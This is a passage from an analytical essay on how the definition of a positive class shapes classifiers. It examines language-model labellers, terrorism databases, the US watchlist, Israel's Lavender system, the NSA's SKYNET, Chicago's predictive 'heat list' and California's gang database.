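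Other studies have also found this widening, though the effect is not always strong. *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* reports that people counted more symptoms as mental illness when clear symptoms became rarer, but the effects were small. In *Hip fracture or not?*, novices were more willing to diagnose a fracture when fractures were rare, while experts showed the opposite pattern.

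People who label training data often get no feedback, because nobody has an independent record of which posts were really threats. It is therefore reasonable to worry that their idea of a threat may widen when a data set is built over months, especially if they are inexperienced. A team could check for this by mixing some early posts into later batches and seeing whether the labels change. Regular corrections from a supervisor might prevent widening, but they could also lead labellers to miss rare threats.

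### Language models that label

Developers increasingly give the labelling to a language model, which can apply a long guideline to thousands of posts without tiring. They hope the model will apply the written definition, but it might instead rely on what it already associates with the category's name, or copy the pattern in any labelled examples it receives. These three methods usually produce the same labels, so a high accuracy score can't show which one the model is using.

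In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of definitions from that of label names. In the guidelines for three collections of political texts, they gave each definition the name of a different category, so the definition of a march might appear under "rally". A model that follows the definitions should then call a march a "rally". The small open model Mistral-7B rarely applied the labels this way across ten such rearrangements.

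| Collection | Categories | Followed the new definition | Kept the original name |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 8 | 11% | 56% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 13% | 21% |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3% | 30% |

Most of the remaining answers were other categories. Llama-3.3-70B, a model about ten times larger, followed the definitions in about a quarter of cases on the first two collections and in none on the third, but still kept the original names about half the time. Fine-tuning, or further training on labelled examples, made the smaller models more accurate under the normal guidelines. Under the scrambled guidelines, it made them keep the original names more often, by 5 to 29 percentage points, and reliably increased their use of the definitions in only one of six comparisons.

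Labelled examples had a much larger effect than definitions. Mishra and colleagues scrambled every definition but kept the original labels on the examples in the prompt. Mistral's F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1) was about 0.02 against the new definitions. When they relabelled the same examples to match the new definitions, the score rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. In a separate test with normal guidelines, they added similar examples to the prompt, then compared the model with a method that only copied the most common label among those examples. On two of the datasets, copying achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that the model got from the examples.

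A person might also struggle with guidelines that define a march as a rally, so the test is harsher than ordinary use. It also moves definitions between existing categories rather than redrawing a boundary. But it suggests a risk for anyone who does redraw one. If the airport amends its guideline to exclude jokes but leaves old examples in the prompt that mark jokes as threats, the model may well keep following the examples.

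### Classifiers that read the policy each time they run

Some classifiers take the definition of the positive class as an input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) that takes a policy written by the operator along with each piece of content. It writes out its reasoning about the policy before classifying the content. The operator can change what counts as positive by editing the policy, without relabelling old examples or retraining the model. In principle, this moves that decision from labellers to whoever writes the policy, but only if the model follows the policy.

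*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) tests this on a faster kind of classifier. For each request, the user supplies several options, each with a short name and a written definition, and the model returns a probability for each option without generating any text. For example, a company might name two options "escalate" and "hold" and define "escalate" as covering customers on a certain plan who ask for a refund. The table gives the accuracy of one such model, LAYA-TD. On the ordinary tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, the names alone indicate the right answer. On the policy tasks, only the definitions contain the rule, and guessing would score 50%.

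| What the model received | Ordinary tasks | Policy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful names and definitions | 84.9% | 74.2% |
| Meaningful names only | 85.6% | 56.9% |
| Definitions, with options named A and B | 79.7% | 89.3% |
| Definitions under the wrong names | 13.6% | 83.6% |
| Neither | 56.9% | 52.8% |

On the ordinary tasks, deleting every definition made no real difference. The model could use the definitions, since it scored 79.7% from them alone, but they had little effect when it also had a meaningful name. On the policy tasks, replacing the names with A and B raised accuracy by 15 points. Wrong names also lowered accuracy less than correct ones there, but this varied between models, and a closely related model fell to 53%.

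Azizi and colleagues traced the problem to one line of code. LAYA's software puts each option's name in front of its definition before passing the text to the model. A rival system, VON, passes on only the definition, and its answers stayed the same whatever the names were. When the researchers removed the names from LAYA's input, its accuracy on the policy tasks rose from 74.2% to 89.1%. When they added names that contradicted the definitions to VON's input, its accuracy on the ordinary tasks fell from 85.1% to 22.8%. Ordinary language models had the same weakness. Mistral-7B's accuracy on the policy tasks, for example, rose from 72.3% to 87.7% when the researchers renamed the options A and B.

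Removing the names lowered LAYA's accuracy on the ordinary tasks from 84.9% to 80.7%. A name helps when the operator means by it what most people mean. But operators write detailed definitions largely because they want something other than the usual meaning, for example to exclude jokes from "threat" or include praise of an attack in "terrorist content". A familiar name is therefore most likely to mislead the model on adjacent categories.

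Operators don't need labelled data to check whether option names affect a model's decisions. Azizi and colleagues recommend asking the same question twice, changing the option names but keeping the definitions the same. If the probabilities change, the names are affecting the decision. The model's confidence is not a safe substitute for this check, because in their tests it tended to be higher on wrong answers than on right ones when a name and its definition disagreed.

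Together, the two papers suggest that examples influence these models most, followed by names and then definitions. But both papers tested fairly small open models, and neither tested gpt-oss-safeguard. Models that reason about a policy before answering may follow it more closely, and the far more capable models that the leading companies now sell may too. That would be worth testing before an operator relies on it.

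Agreement with human labellers would not show that a model is applying the written definition. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, argues that a model can match people's labels by picking up on words that merely tend to accompany the concept being labelled. Pita cites studies that used language models to find appeals to authority in online comments. The meaning of "authority" stayed the same, but the results differed between prompts. When researchers asked GPT-4 about each moral theme separately, it found only about 15% of the comments that people had marked as appeals to authority. When other researchers listed all the themes at once, it marked far too many comments, and only 13% to 19% of those were correct.

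Pita proposes breaking a construct into parts, having the model quote the text that supports each part, and combining the answers by a written rule. This would make it much easier to see why a post was flagged. But it resembles the factual method that produced harsher labels in the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues. Pita's parts can include matters of judgment, such as the writer's attitude towards someone's suffering, so the same bias may not appear. Still, a team using the method should compare its results with people's direct judgments of whether a post breaks the rule.

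### What a definition of terrorism leaves open

Some labelling decisions are difficult even when experts apply a definition they wrote themselves. Byman and McCabe work on a database of terrorism in the United States at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. In September 2025 they reported that left-wing incidents had risen from a low base in the first half of the year, while right-wing incidents had fallen considerably. The White House and members of Congress took up the findings, and critics questioned how the two researchers had decided what to count. Byman and McCabe responded in *The Difficulty of Coding Terrorism* (2025), which lists eleven difficulties that arise after a researcher has chosen a definition.

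The CSIS database generally leaves out politically motivated attacks on property that harm nobody, such as the hundreds carried out by the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front. It includes some serious property destruction where the history of the issue makes the attack an implicit threat to life, mostly arson against religious institutions, political offices and targets connected with abortion. Some critics on the right objected that this approach excluded attacks on Tesla cars and facilities in early 2025. The database also leaves out most riots, but includes premeditated attacks carried out under cover of one.

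Other decisions depend on what the attacker was thinking. The man who tried to assassinate Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, in 2024 chose an obviously political target, but he apparently had no clear political grievance and had reportedly looked up events for both Trump and Joe Biden. The CSIS researchers separate terrorism from hate crimes aimed only at the immediate victims by asking whether a reasonable person would expect news of the violence to reach and influence a wider community. Two careful people could answer differently about the same attack. Mental illness can also make it hard to tell whether an attacker was deliberately pursuing a political cause.

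A few such decisions can change the overall findings, because the United States has relatively few terrorist incidents each year. In January 2025 Riley Jane English approached police in Washington with two Molotov cocktails and a knife, said that the plan had been to kill senior officials, and surrendered. Byman and McCabe accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether this was a terrorist plot. Adding it to a category with only five incidents in half a year would increase that category's total by 20%.

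The database also contains only the plots that somebody discovered. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American agencies watched for jihadist plots more closely than for others, so they detected and reported more of them. Some of those plots might never have become attacks without the government's involvement. A classifier trained on these records would learn whom the agencies were watching as well as what terrorists do.

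## Suspects, associates and operatives: terrorism watchlists and targeting systems

Terrorism records also include people because of someone they know. Contact with a terrorist can be evidence that a person is helping to plan an attack, but terrorists also have ordinary contact with their children, landlords and barbers, so any list of suspects needs a rule about associates. The rule for the US watchlist is unusually easy to study because a 2013 version leaked.

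American officials check the watchlist, formally the Terrorist Screening Dataset, when someone books a flight, applies for a visa or a security clearance, or buys a gun. Police check it during traffic stops. The FBI administers the Threat Screening Center, which maintains the list. The Intercept's *March 2013 Watchlisting Guidance* (2014) reproduces the manual officials then used to decide whom to add. The government revised the manual in 2023 and has made only parts of the new version public. GAO, Congress's audit office, published some of the current criteria in *Terrorist Watchlist* in August 2025.

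### Suspicion, support and terrorism

The standard for listing someone is reasonable suspicion. In 2013 officials needed an objective factual basis, not just a hunch, but did not need "irrefutable evidence or concrete facts". The standard is so far below criminal proof that someone can stay on the list after a jury acquits them of terrorism.

Officials had to suspect the person of knowingly engaging in conduct "constituting, in preparation for, in aid of, or related to" terrorism. The first two phrases cover attackers and plotters, and "in aid of" covers people who help them, but "related to" has no clear limit. A journalist who interviews militants is knowingly doing something related to terrorism, although another part of the manual prohibited listing anyone solely for constitutionally protected activity. The current standard, as GAO gives it, replaces "related to" with "in furtherance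 of", which looks narrower because an interview does not obviously further terrorism. But it also covers people who *intend* to engage in such conduct, which the 2013 definition of a suspected terrorist did not mention.

The 2013 manual's definition of terrorism combined several legal definitions. The federal criminal code's definition of international terrorism requires violence, or acts dangerous to human life, that would break American criminal law. The manual added acts dangerous to property or infrastructure, and required only that an act "may be" illegal. It also included support for terrorism, such as giving money or transport to someone the giver *should* have known was planning an attack.

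If terrorism includes supporting terrorists, then conduct in aid of terrorism includes helping a supporter. Read literally, the 2013 wording could cover someone who lends a car to a friend who raises money for a banned group, if officials reasonably suspect that the lender knew about the fundraising.

### Association as evidence and association as the criterion

The 2013 manual had two ways of listing an associate. Under the ordinary standard, association was treated as evidence, and officials needed specific information about the relationship that made them suspect the associate of involvement. They were to consider what the two people did together, how often they met and how close they were. Cleaning a suspect's office or delivering goods to a suspect's house did not count. Under the manual, the statement that someone "provides false travel documentation for Al-Qaida operatives" was adequate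 information, but a bare label such as "is a supporter" was not.

The manual, however, made exceptions to the reasonable suspicion standard, and several of them used association itself as the criterion. The main example covered the foreign spouses and unmarried children under 21 of foreign terrorism suspects. Officials needed no negative information about these relatives beyond the relationship. The manual stated that they could not be considered terrorists on that basis, but it still directed officials to nominate them to the terrorist watchlist. Children were supposed to come off the list at 21, and officials were not to nominate a former spouse without a separate reason for suspicion.

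Parents and siblings did not qualify for this exception. Officials could keep their details in the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment (TIDE), the classified database that supplies names to the watchlist, but needed reasonable suspicion to add them to the watchlist. This distinction came from immigration law, which can bar the spouses and children of foreigners excluded for recent terrorist activity, and not from any finding that spouses and children are more dangerous than parents and siblings.

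Other exceptions allowed foreigners to be watchlisted if they endorsed terrorist activity or represented a group that did. One, known as "label plus", applied to foreigners whom credible sources described as extremists, jihadists, militants, mujahideen or insurgents, if the context suggested a link to terrorism. Another code covered people who had a defined relationship with a suspect but whose involvement was unknown, and a separate one covered people about whom the information was very limited or of doubtful reliability. Records with either of these two codes could go to visa and immigration officials.

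GAO's description suggests that the exceptions now affect more people's lives than visa applicants'.

| | 2013 manual | Current criteria, according to GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Loosest link to terrorism | "Related to" | "In furtherance of" |
| Intending to take part | Not in the definition of a suspected terrorist | Part of the reasonable suspicion standard |
| People covered by exceptions | Mainly foreigners, including permanent residents | People associated with suspects, including some US citizens |
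| Purpose of exceptions | Visa and immigration screening | Also transport workers' credentials and faster airport screening |

A US citizen who is on the list only as an exception may be refused a place in a faster airport screening programme. The 2013 manual already allowed some exceptions involving Americans, so part of this difference may come from what GAO chose to describe.

The screening center keeps the exceptions in a separate subset, which preserves the distinction between core and adjacent cases. A developer who trained a model on the whole list as a single positive class would lose that distinction. In the notation used earlier, *λ* would be close to 1 for suspects' foreign spouses and close to 0 for their brothers, but the model would probably not reproduce that legal boundary. It might learn that sharing an address with a suspect predicts a positive label, and then flag a brother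 who lives with the suspect.

### Who nominates and who writes the rules

Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies nominate people to the list. The National Counterterrorism Center processes international terrorism nominations, and the FBI alone makes purely domestic ones. The screening center makes the final decision on both. Under the 2013 manual, an official who thought reasonable people could disagree about a case was to send it for review. This rule works like a low threshold at the first stage and makes the reviewers' judgment more important.

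An agency could also widen the class by determining, through its internal process, that a group was engaged in terrorism. It could then nominate the group's members and active participants without specific information about what each had done, even if the government had not formally designated the group as terrorist. The agency had to notify the two centers in writing, but an email was sufficient.

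The rules come from the executive branch. President George W. Bush used the phrase "in aid of, or related to" in the 2003 directive that led to the watchlist. According to a January 2025 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, an informal council of agencies drafts the manual and the National Security Council approves it. A White House committee of deputies approved the 2010 version, for example. Congress has given the National Counterterrorism Center a statutory role in collecting information on suspects but did not write the manual's criteria. The agencies that use the list therefore have a large say in whom it covers. They know what screening requires, but they will also get most of the blame if they fail to list an attacker, while an unnecessary listing mainly harms the person listed.

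The class can also grow without any change to the manual. In 2025 the government designated eight drug cartels and gangs as foreign terrorist organisations. The FBI expected this to significantly increase the information it could hold on organised criminals, according to its announcement in Punjab Outlook's *The Terrorist Screening Center Changes Name to the Threat Screening Center*. It had just replaced "Terrorist" with "Threat" in the center's name to reflect a wider mission. The 2013 manual treated identified members of designated organisations as known terrorists, so under a similar rule, designating a cartel moves its identified members from ordinary criminals into that category.

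### How many people are on the list

The oversight board counted about 1.1 million people on the watchlist in August 2024. Fewer than 6,000 of them, about half of 1%, were US persons (citizens and permanent residents). Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* rounds the same figures. But CBS News (2023) put the total at about 2 million at the end of 2023, up from 120,000 in 2003 and 1.16 million in 2017.

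The two counts probably measured different things. If both were right and measured the same thing, the list would have lost nearly half its people in eight months. A suspect who uses several names can have several records, so a count of records will exceed a count of people. Someone could also have confused the watchlist with TIDE, which held about 2.5 million identities in October 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist*. Or one count may include the exceptions while the other does not. The screening center does not publish its own total, so an outsider cannot tell which explanation is right. The board's figure is safer to use because its members could examine classified material. The board had only one member by April 2026, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), so another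 independent count is less likely.

Even on the lower count, the list is about nine times as long as it was in 2003. A wider definition may explain only part of that growth, because agencies also share more information than they did then and new armed groups have appeared since.

### The security case for a broad list

On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about him, and his name was in TIDE but not on the watchlist. The government reviewed its watchlist criteria and issued new ones in July 2010. The 2013 version told officials not to dismiss a report merely because it came from one uncorroborated source, such as a person who walked in with information, a description that fits the father's warning.

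People who defend a broad list also point out that being on it is not a finding of guilt. Russ Travers, a former intelligence official who helped create the watchlist, told CBS News that being listed means an agency has decided "This person needs a closer look". Officials who encounter a listed person at a border record what they learn, so the closer look can produce new information. An associate may also lead investigators to a suspect they cannot find.

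The consequences of a listing vary, too. People on the No Fly List cannot board flights to, from or over the United States, but officials can list them only if they believe they pose a threat of particular kinds of violence. People on the Selectee List can fly after extra screening. Under the threshold rule *F* / (*F* + *M*), it is reasonable to require less evidence when a false alarm harms the person less, so a closer look at a passport may be justified at a probability far too low to justify a flight ban.

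This is a good argument for a low threshold, but it does not support the family exception, which requires no estimate of danger. Visa officers have a separate reason to know about a suspect's spouse, because immigration law may require them to refuse the spouse a visa even if the spouse is not dangerous. That reason does not apply to an American who wants expedited airport screening.

False alarms may also do more harm than is apparent from Washington. Local police who stop someone on the main list get a warning from the screening system to approach with caution, and GAO later reported that the FBI had not ensured that local forces knew the watchlist policies and were trained in them. Because the government generally refuses to confirm who is on the list, an innocent associate rarely gets a chance to explain the relationship.

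### The domestic terrorism label in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 President Donald Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, or NSPM-7, on domestic terrorism and political violence. He had issued a different memorandum with the same number in October 2017, during his first term. The 2017 memorandum was about sharing information on national security threats such as hackers and organised criminals, and it helps to explain the screening center's wider mission.

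*Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), the government's memorandum in the Federal Register, cites the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk, two attempts on Trump's life and an increase of more than 1,000% in attacks on immigration officers. It attributes such violence to organised campaigns rather than isolated incidents. It therefore calls for investigations of "all participants", including the networks, organisations and funding sources behind the violence. On this account, someone who pays for an attack belongs in the core category along with the attacker, and investigators who look only at the attacker will miss the people who make further attacks possible.

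Byman and McCabe found a rise in left-wing incidents, which offers some support for the claim that violence was increasing. But a count of incidents cannot show that organised campaigns were behind them. The claim about campaigns matters more for the class definition because it is the reason for including funders and organisations.

Critics argue that the government has stretched the idea of participation much too far. *Enemies of the State* (Jindia and Benavidez, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Free Press, objects that prosecutors use texts between friends and leaflets about constitutional rights as evidence of serious terrorism offences, and calls this guilt by association. *The Trump administration’s global campaign against ‘radical left terrorism’* (Haas, 2026) calls the memorandum a major conceptual shift, because earlier counterterrorism policy had concentrated on foreign threats.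 The same article, republished as The Conversation's *Trump Admin’s Campaign Against ‘Radical Left Terrorism’* (2026), describes the memorandum as the legal engine of a wave of terrorism prosecutions against left-wing protesters, and reports that the campaign became international in July 2026. In December, *How the Trump administration is using a post-9/11 counterterrorism tool at home* (Yousef, 2026) reported growing evidence that the government was using its post-9/11 methods against domestic targets.

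Jindia and Benavidez accept that the memorandum gives the government no new powers. The memorandum can still change who receives the label, because it directs investigators where to look and encourages agencies to treat what they find as terrorism. The FBI can open a counterterrorism investigation into an American and then nominate that person to the watchlist, so more investigations could eventually put more Americans on the list even if the criteria stayed the same. The board's count of fewer than 6,000 US persons dates from a year before the memorandum. The 2013 manual prohibited listing people for political purposes or solely for protected activity, but protected activity could still form part of the case against someone.

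### Lavender and the definition of an operative

Officials choose the people on a watchlist one at a time or as members of a group. A learned system can extend those choices to a whole population. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that the Israeli army had used such a system, Lavender, to choose people to bomb in Gaza. Abraham's sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war.

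According to these officers, the system learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. Association appears to have been important evidence. Abraham also found a book by the commander of Israel's signals-intelligence unit that described a similar machine and gave being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant as an example of something that could raise a person's score.

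An officer who had worked with the data scientists training Lavender said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had put civil defence workers, whose jobs include rescuing people from bombed buildings, in the training data. The officer objected partly because a model that learns these workers' patterns of communication becomes more likely to pick out other civilians by mistake, which should worry even someone who considers the workers legitimate targets. The broad labels in the worked example with a million people had the same effect.

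Another officer said the number of targets kept changing because it depended on what the army counted as a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the system's targets included civil defence staff and police officers. The officer thought these people helped the Hamas government but did not endanger soldiers.

The officers also said that the army approved widespread use of Lavender after staff checked several hundred of its choices by hand and found it 90% accurate. But the staff were checking whether each person was affiliated with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force. Suppose that 90 people in a sample of 100 were affiliated and, to invent a number, that 25 of those 90 were police officers or rescue workers. The system's precision would be 90% for finding affiliates but 65% for finding fighters, so the reported accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing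 who counted as affiliated. Even on the army's own figure, 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have no real connection to an armed group.

The army denied using an artificial intelligence system to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers could attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts partly overlap, since a database that combines intelligence could also produce scores. They conflict over how analysts reviewed targets, because the officers said analysts often spent about 20 seconds on each one, mainly to check that it was a man.

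The anonymous testimony supports some of these claims better than others. Six people with direct experience agreed that the system existed and that the army relied on it heavily, and none had an obvious reason to invent a story that implicated themselves. The claim about the training data seems to rest on one of them, an officer who was in a good position to know. People outside the army can't tell from these accounts how many civil defence workers were in the data, which definition applied on a particular day, or how many people died because of it. They would need the training data and a dated record of the definitions.

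### SKYNET and men of military age

SKYNET, a US National Security Agency program, had a narrower target. Leaked slides from 2012 describe how it searched the phone records of about 55 million people in Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers. The developers had only a handful of known couriers to learn from. When they set one version to find half of them, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of everyone else, which would be about 99,000 people in a population of 55 million. One slide named the person with the highest score as Ahmad Zaidan, who was Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad and had interviewed Osama bin Laden. In phone records, a reporter who travels to meet al-Qaeda's leaders can look much like a courier. The slides do not show that the agency used the scores to choose targets for drone strikes.

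Association can also determine the label after someone has died. In 2012 officials told *The New York Times* that the Obama administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence later proved them innocent. The director of national intelligence denied in 2016 that the government treated every such man as a combatant. If the officials' description was accurate, a strike that killed one commander and four unidentified men would be recorded as killing five combatants and no civilians. The strikes would look almost perfectly precise, and a model trained on the records would learn to classify men near a target as combatants.

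### Whether "terrorist" is a stable construct

Some philosophers of science object to training any model to find terrorists, and they start from the lack of agreement about what terrorism is. The researcher Alex Schmid reviewed more than 100 definitions in 2023 and found that they had, at most, violence in common. The Global Terrorism Database, which many researchers use to train predictive models, counts only acts by non-state groups, although the word "terrorism" first referred to the French revolutionary government's treatment of its own people. Two observers may agree on every fact about a killing and still disagree about whether it was terrorism because they differ over whether the cause was legitimate, which can't be measured the way a person's height can.

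Each training example needs a single label, so somebody's political judgment becomes part of what the model learns to detect. That judgment can change. A model trained on watchlist records from before 2025 would treat most cartel members as negative, and its measured performance would fall on records from after the designations even if the cartels behaved the same. The drop alone would not show whether behavior or the definition had changed. Pooling data that agencies have labeled under different definitions creates a similar problem, because the model learns a mixture that no agency has chosen.

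A model can be useful even when people disagree about how to define what it predicts. The sepsis model that Dutta and colleagues tested ranked patients fairly well under all three definitions. But doctors can follow their patients to find out who became seriously ill. Most people on a terrorism watchlist will never attack anyone, and officials often cannot know whether that is because they were harmless or because someone was watching them. When an army kills a person because of a score, it cannot learn what that person would have done.

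The objection allows for systems that recognise particular people, such as known members of al-Qaeda with a proven record of violence, and for systems that a single agency keeps to itself and uses with its own definition. The second allowance looks too generous. By the officers' account, Lavender belonged to one army, yet the definition of an operative changed from week to week. SKYNET served one agency and had a fairly precise target, but it still misclassified a journalist as a courier.

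Recognising particular people is a safer use, because the model only has to decide whether two records belong to the same person, though it can get that wrong. A whistleblower from the American drone programme described cases in which analysts learned months or years later that a phone they had linked to a target belonged to his mother. Somebody still has to decide whom the system should look for. A face-recognition camera using the 2013 watchlist could correctly identify a suspect's 20-year-old daughter, who would be listed because of her father until she turned 21.

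## Arrests, victims and gang ties: the positive class in predictive policing

A positive class can also combine two groups because the same event involves both. The Chicago Police Department's Strategic Subject List, which the press called the "heat list", estimated how likely a person was to become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting, within 18 months. The department began using the system in 2012 and shut it down in November 2019, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020).

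Suppose the core category is people who will shoot someone, and the adjacent category is people who will be shot but will not shoot anyone. The labels merged the two. A 10% risk could therefore mean a 9% chance of being shot and a 1% chance of shooting someone, or the reverse, and no choice of threshold would separate these cases.

There were reasons to combine victims and offenders. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, note that the two groups overlap a great deal, and including victims gives a model more examples of a rare event. Police also usually learn who was shot, but they learn who fired only if they solve the case. If a city only wants to offer help to people at risk, it may not matter much which group they are in.

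The first version of the system estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim, not of offending, based on their links to past victims. A person had a first-degree link if police had once arrested them together with someone who later died in a homicide. A second-degree link ran through one more person. The police nevertheless treated everyone on the resulting list as a "person of interest".

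### Who received a score

Everyone Chicago police had arrested in the previous four years received a score, even if the arrest had nothing to do with violence. By July 2018, 399,412 people had scores. Victims with no arrest did not receive one, because the department tracked people by a number it issued only when it arrested and fingerprinted them. As the Chicago Office of Inspector General points out, a driver arrested for speeding might have a score when someone with a gunshot wound did not.

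The class definition included victims, but many of them were not in the criminal records. Saunders and colleagues report that 85 of Chicago's 405 homicide victims between March 2013 and March 2014 had no criminal record. A model that scored only people with records would have missed all 85, so even a perfect one could not have exceeded 79% recall for homicide victims. Scoring only people arrested in the past four years would probably lower that ceiling further.

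Version 5 of the model had eight inputs. Three were counts of arrests, for violence, drugs and illegal weapons. Two were counts of the times the person had been the victim of a shooting or of a serious assault. The others were age at the latest arrest, gang affiliation, and whether the person's involvement in crime was rising or falling. Version 6 dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation.

In *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, Posadas (2017) found that age accounted for about 89% of the variation in scores. The analysis used anonymised data that the police department released after a legal dispute with the *Chicago Sun-Times*. A police spokesman had said that people came to the department's attention at a score of 250 out of 500. In the data, 287,404 of 398,684 people, or 72%, scored above 250.

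Posadas also counted 133,474 people in the data who had never been arrested, which contradicts the Inspector General's account. The released file may have left out some kinds of arrest. The Inspector General's office could question police staff about who qualified, so its account is probably more reliable.

### One score for help and for prosecution

The department used the scores in programmes with very different aims. Under its Custom Notification Program, officers, social workers and community leaders visited people at risk, warned them about the consequences of violence and offered them services. The county sheriff used the scores to choose people in custody for a voluntary programme that taught conflict resolution and anger management. But district commanders could use a score to select people for a programme, run with prosecutors, that sought to "detain, convict, and incarcerate" repeat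 offenders.

The score was one of ten possible criteria for that prosecution programme, and having been the victim of a shooting was another. The injury could therefore count twice towards a person's eligibility, once directly and once through the score. The offer of help also carried a risk, because people who received a notification could face harsher charges if police arrested them again.

A wrong prediction has different consequences in each programme. If the city offers counselling to someone who is likely to be shot but not to shoot anyone, it has reached one of the people the programme is for. If a prosecutor seeks a longer sentence for the same person because of the score, that is a false alarm. Under the threshold rule *F* / (*F* + *M*), the prosecution programme needed a much higher threshold and a score that measured offending alone. According to Saunders and colleagues, the developers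 later listed specific risk factors beside each name to help police choose a suitable response, though the score still combined the two groups.

Many officers did not know whom the system covered. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that 16.3% of people with a version 5 score were confirmed gang members. One district commander guessed that about 95% were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said all of them were. Several senior officers also believed the department used the scores only for notifications, but officers began mentioning them in arrest reports in March 2015. Prosecutors and other outside agencies could read these reports without any guidance on what the scores meant. An official who assumed that everyone with a score was in a gang would have been wrong about five times out of six.

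The department did not control the model either. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology calculated the scores from anonymised records, and the police then matched them to names. When the department decided to end the programme in 2019, it had still not received the algorithm.

### The evaluation of the first list

Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation RAND evaluated the first version. In March 2013 the department gave its district commanders a list of 426 people. The list was based on risk scores, but officials had adjusted it and left off some people with high scores, which allowed the researchers to build a comparison group. They started with 17,754 other people who had at least one link to a homicide victim and gave more weight to those who most resembled people on the list in age, arrests, police contacts and risk score.

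People on the list were no less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide over the following year. After the list appeared, the city had about four fewer homicides a month, but the researchers found similar drops when they tested start dates several months earlier, so the decline had begun before the list.

The list's one measurable effect was that people on it were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting as similar people who were not. The model was meant to predict who might be killed, but the department told the researchers that officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting.

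This result rests on nine arrests among the people on the list and five in the matched group, and officials may have chosen people for reasons the data did not capture. But if the nine had really shot someone, the list helped to solve crimes, and Saunders and colleagues accept that it may have "improved justice". They could not test this, because an arrest does not show that the police had the right person. The arrests could also affect later versions of the model. If its developers counted people arrested for shootings as parties to violence, using the list to find suspects would have created new positive labels among people already on it.

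The list's accuracy also depends on what counts as a correct prediction. These are the results for the 426 people after one year.

| Definition of a correct prediction | People | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting or arrested for one | 29 | 6.8% |
| Arrested for a shooting | 9 | 2.1% |
| Victim of a homicide | 3 | 0.7% |

At least 20 of the 29 people in the first row were there only as victims. Judging by arrests, an officer who assumed everyone on the list was a shooter would have been correct for one person in 47, although some shooters may not have been caught. People on the list were still killed at about twice the rate of others with links to a victim, and over 200 times the rate of residents with no criminal record.

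The model's developers reported that 29% of the 400 people with the highest scores in a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is a large improvement, but the figure covers the combined class, so a prosecutor cannot tell from it how many of those people fired a gun.

Most districts did little with the list except contact the people on it more often, and only one had a formal programme to offer help. The evaluation therefore cannot show whether a well-run service for likely victims would have saved lives. The Inspector General found that nobody had evaluated versions 2 to 5, even though police used version 5 for more than two years.

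### Gang membership as a label

The Chicago model used gang affiliation as an input, but police officers decide who is classified as a gang member. Chicago's rules on releasing arrested people without bail let officers treat someone as a gang member if a police database already identified them as one. An officer could therefore rely on another officer's mistaken classification as evidence.

California's police forces share a gang database called CalGang, which listed more than 150,000 people in 2016. Officers could add anyone who met two criteria from a list that included having gang tattoos, wearing gang clothing, spending time in a gang area and associating with known members. Admitting gang membership when entering jail was enough by itself.

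In *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016), the California State Auditor checked the entries for 100 people from four law enforcement agencies. The agencies could not justify including 13 of them. The agencies had recorded 563 gang-membership criteria for the 100 people, and 131 of these, or 23%, lacked adequate support. According to the wider database, 42 people were less than a year old when officers added them, and 28 of those 42 had admitted to being gang members.

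An audit like this finds entries that don't meet the definition. It would approve the entry for a teenager who lives in a gang's territory and spends time with a cousin in the gang, because the teenager meets two criteria. If the database is supposed to contain gang *members*, the definition is too wide. People who live in an area with an active gang can hardly avoid meeting the location criterion, so they effectively need to meet only one more to be included.

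California changed how the database was run more than the idea behind it. From 2017, police had to notify most adults before adding them, as they already did for children, and people could contest the decision. The state's Department of Justice then took over supervision from a committee of the police forces that used the database. In 2020, after prosecutors charged Los Angeles officers with falsifying information about people they had stopped, the department blocked access to all the records that the city's police had entered.

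### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

In Chicago, arrests determined who received a score and supplied much of the data used to calculate it. The Inspector General objected that the model treated an arrest as proof of guilt, even if prosecutors had dropped the charges or a jury had acquitted the person. Using convictions instead would address that objection, but courts take months or years to reach a verdict, and convictions would still miss crimes that the police never discover.

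Police records include only the crimes that police learn about. Suppose that two neighbourhoods each have 100 drug offences a month, and police record 20 in one and 10 in the other because they patrol the first more heavily. A model trained on these records will predict twice as much crime in the first neighbourhood. If police then send extra patrols there and find 20% more offences, the next month's records will show 24 offences against 10, even though each neighbourhood still has 100.

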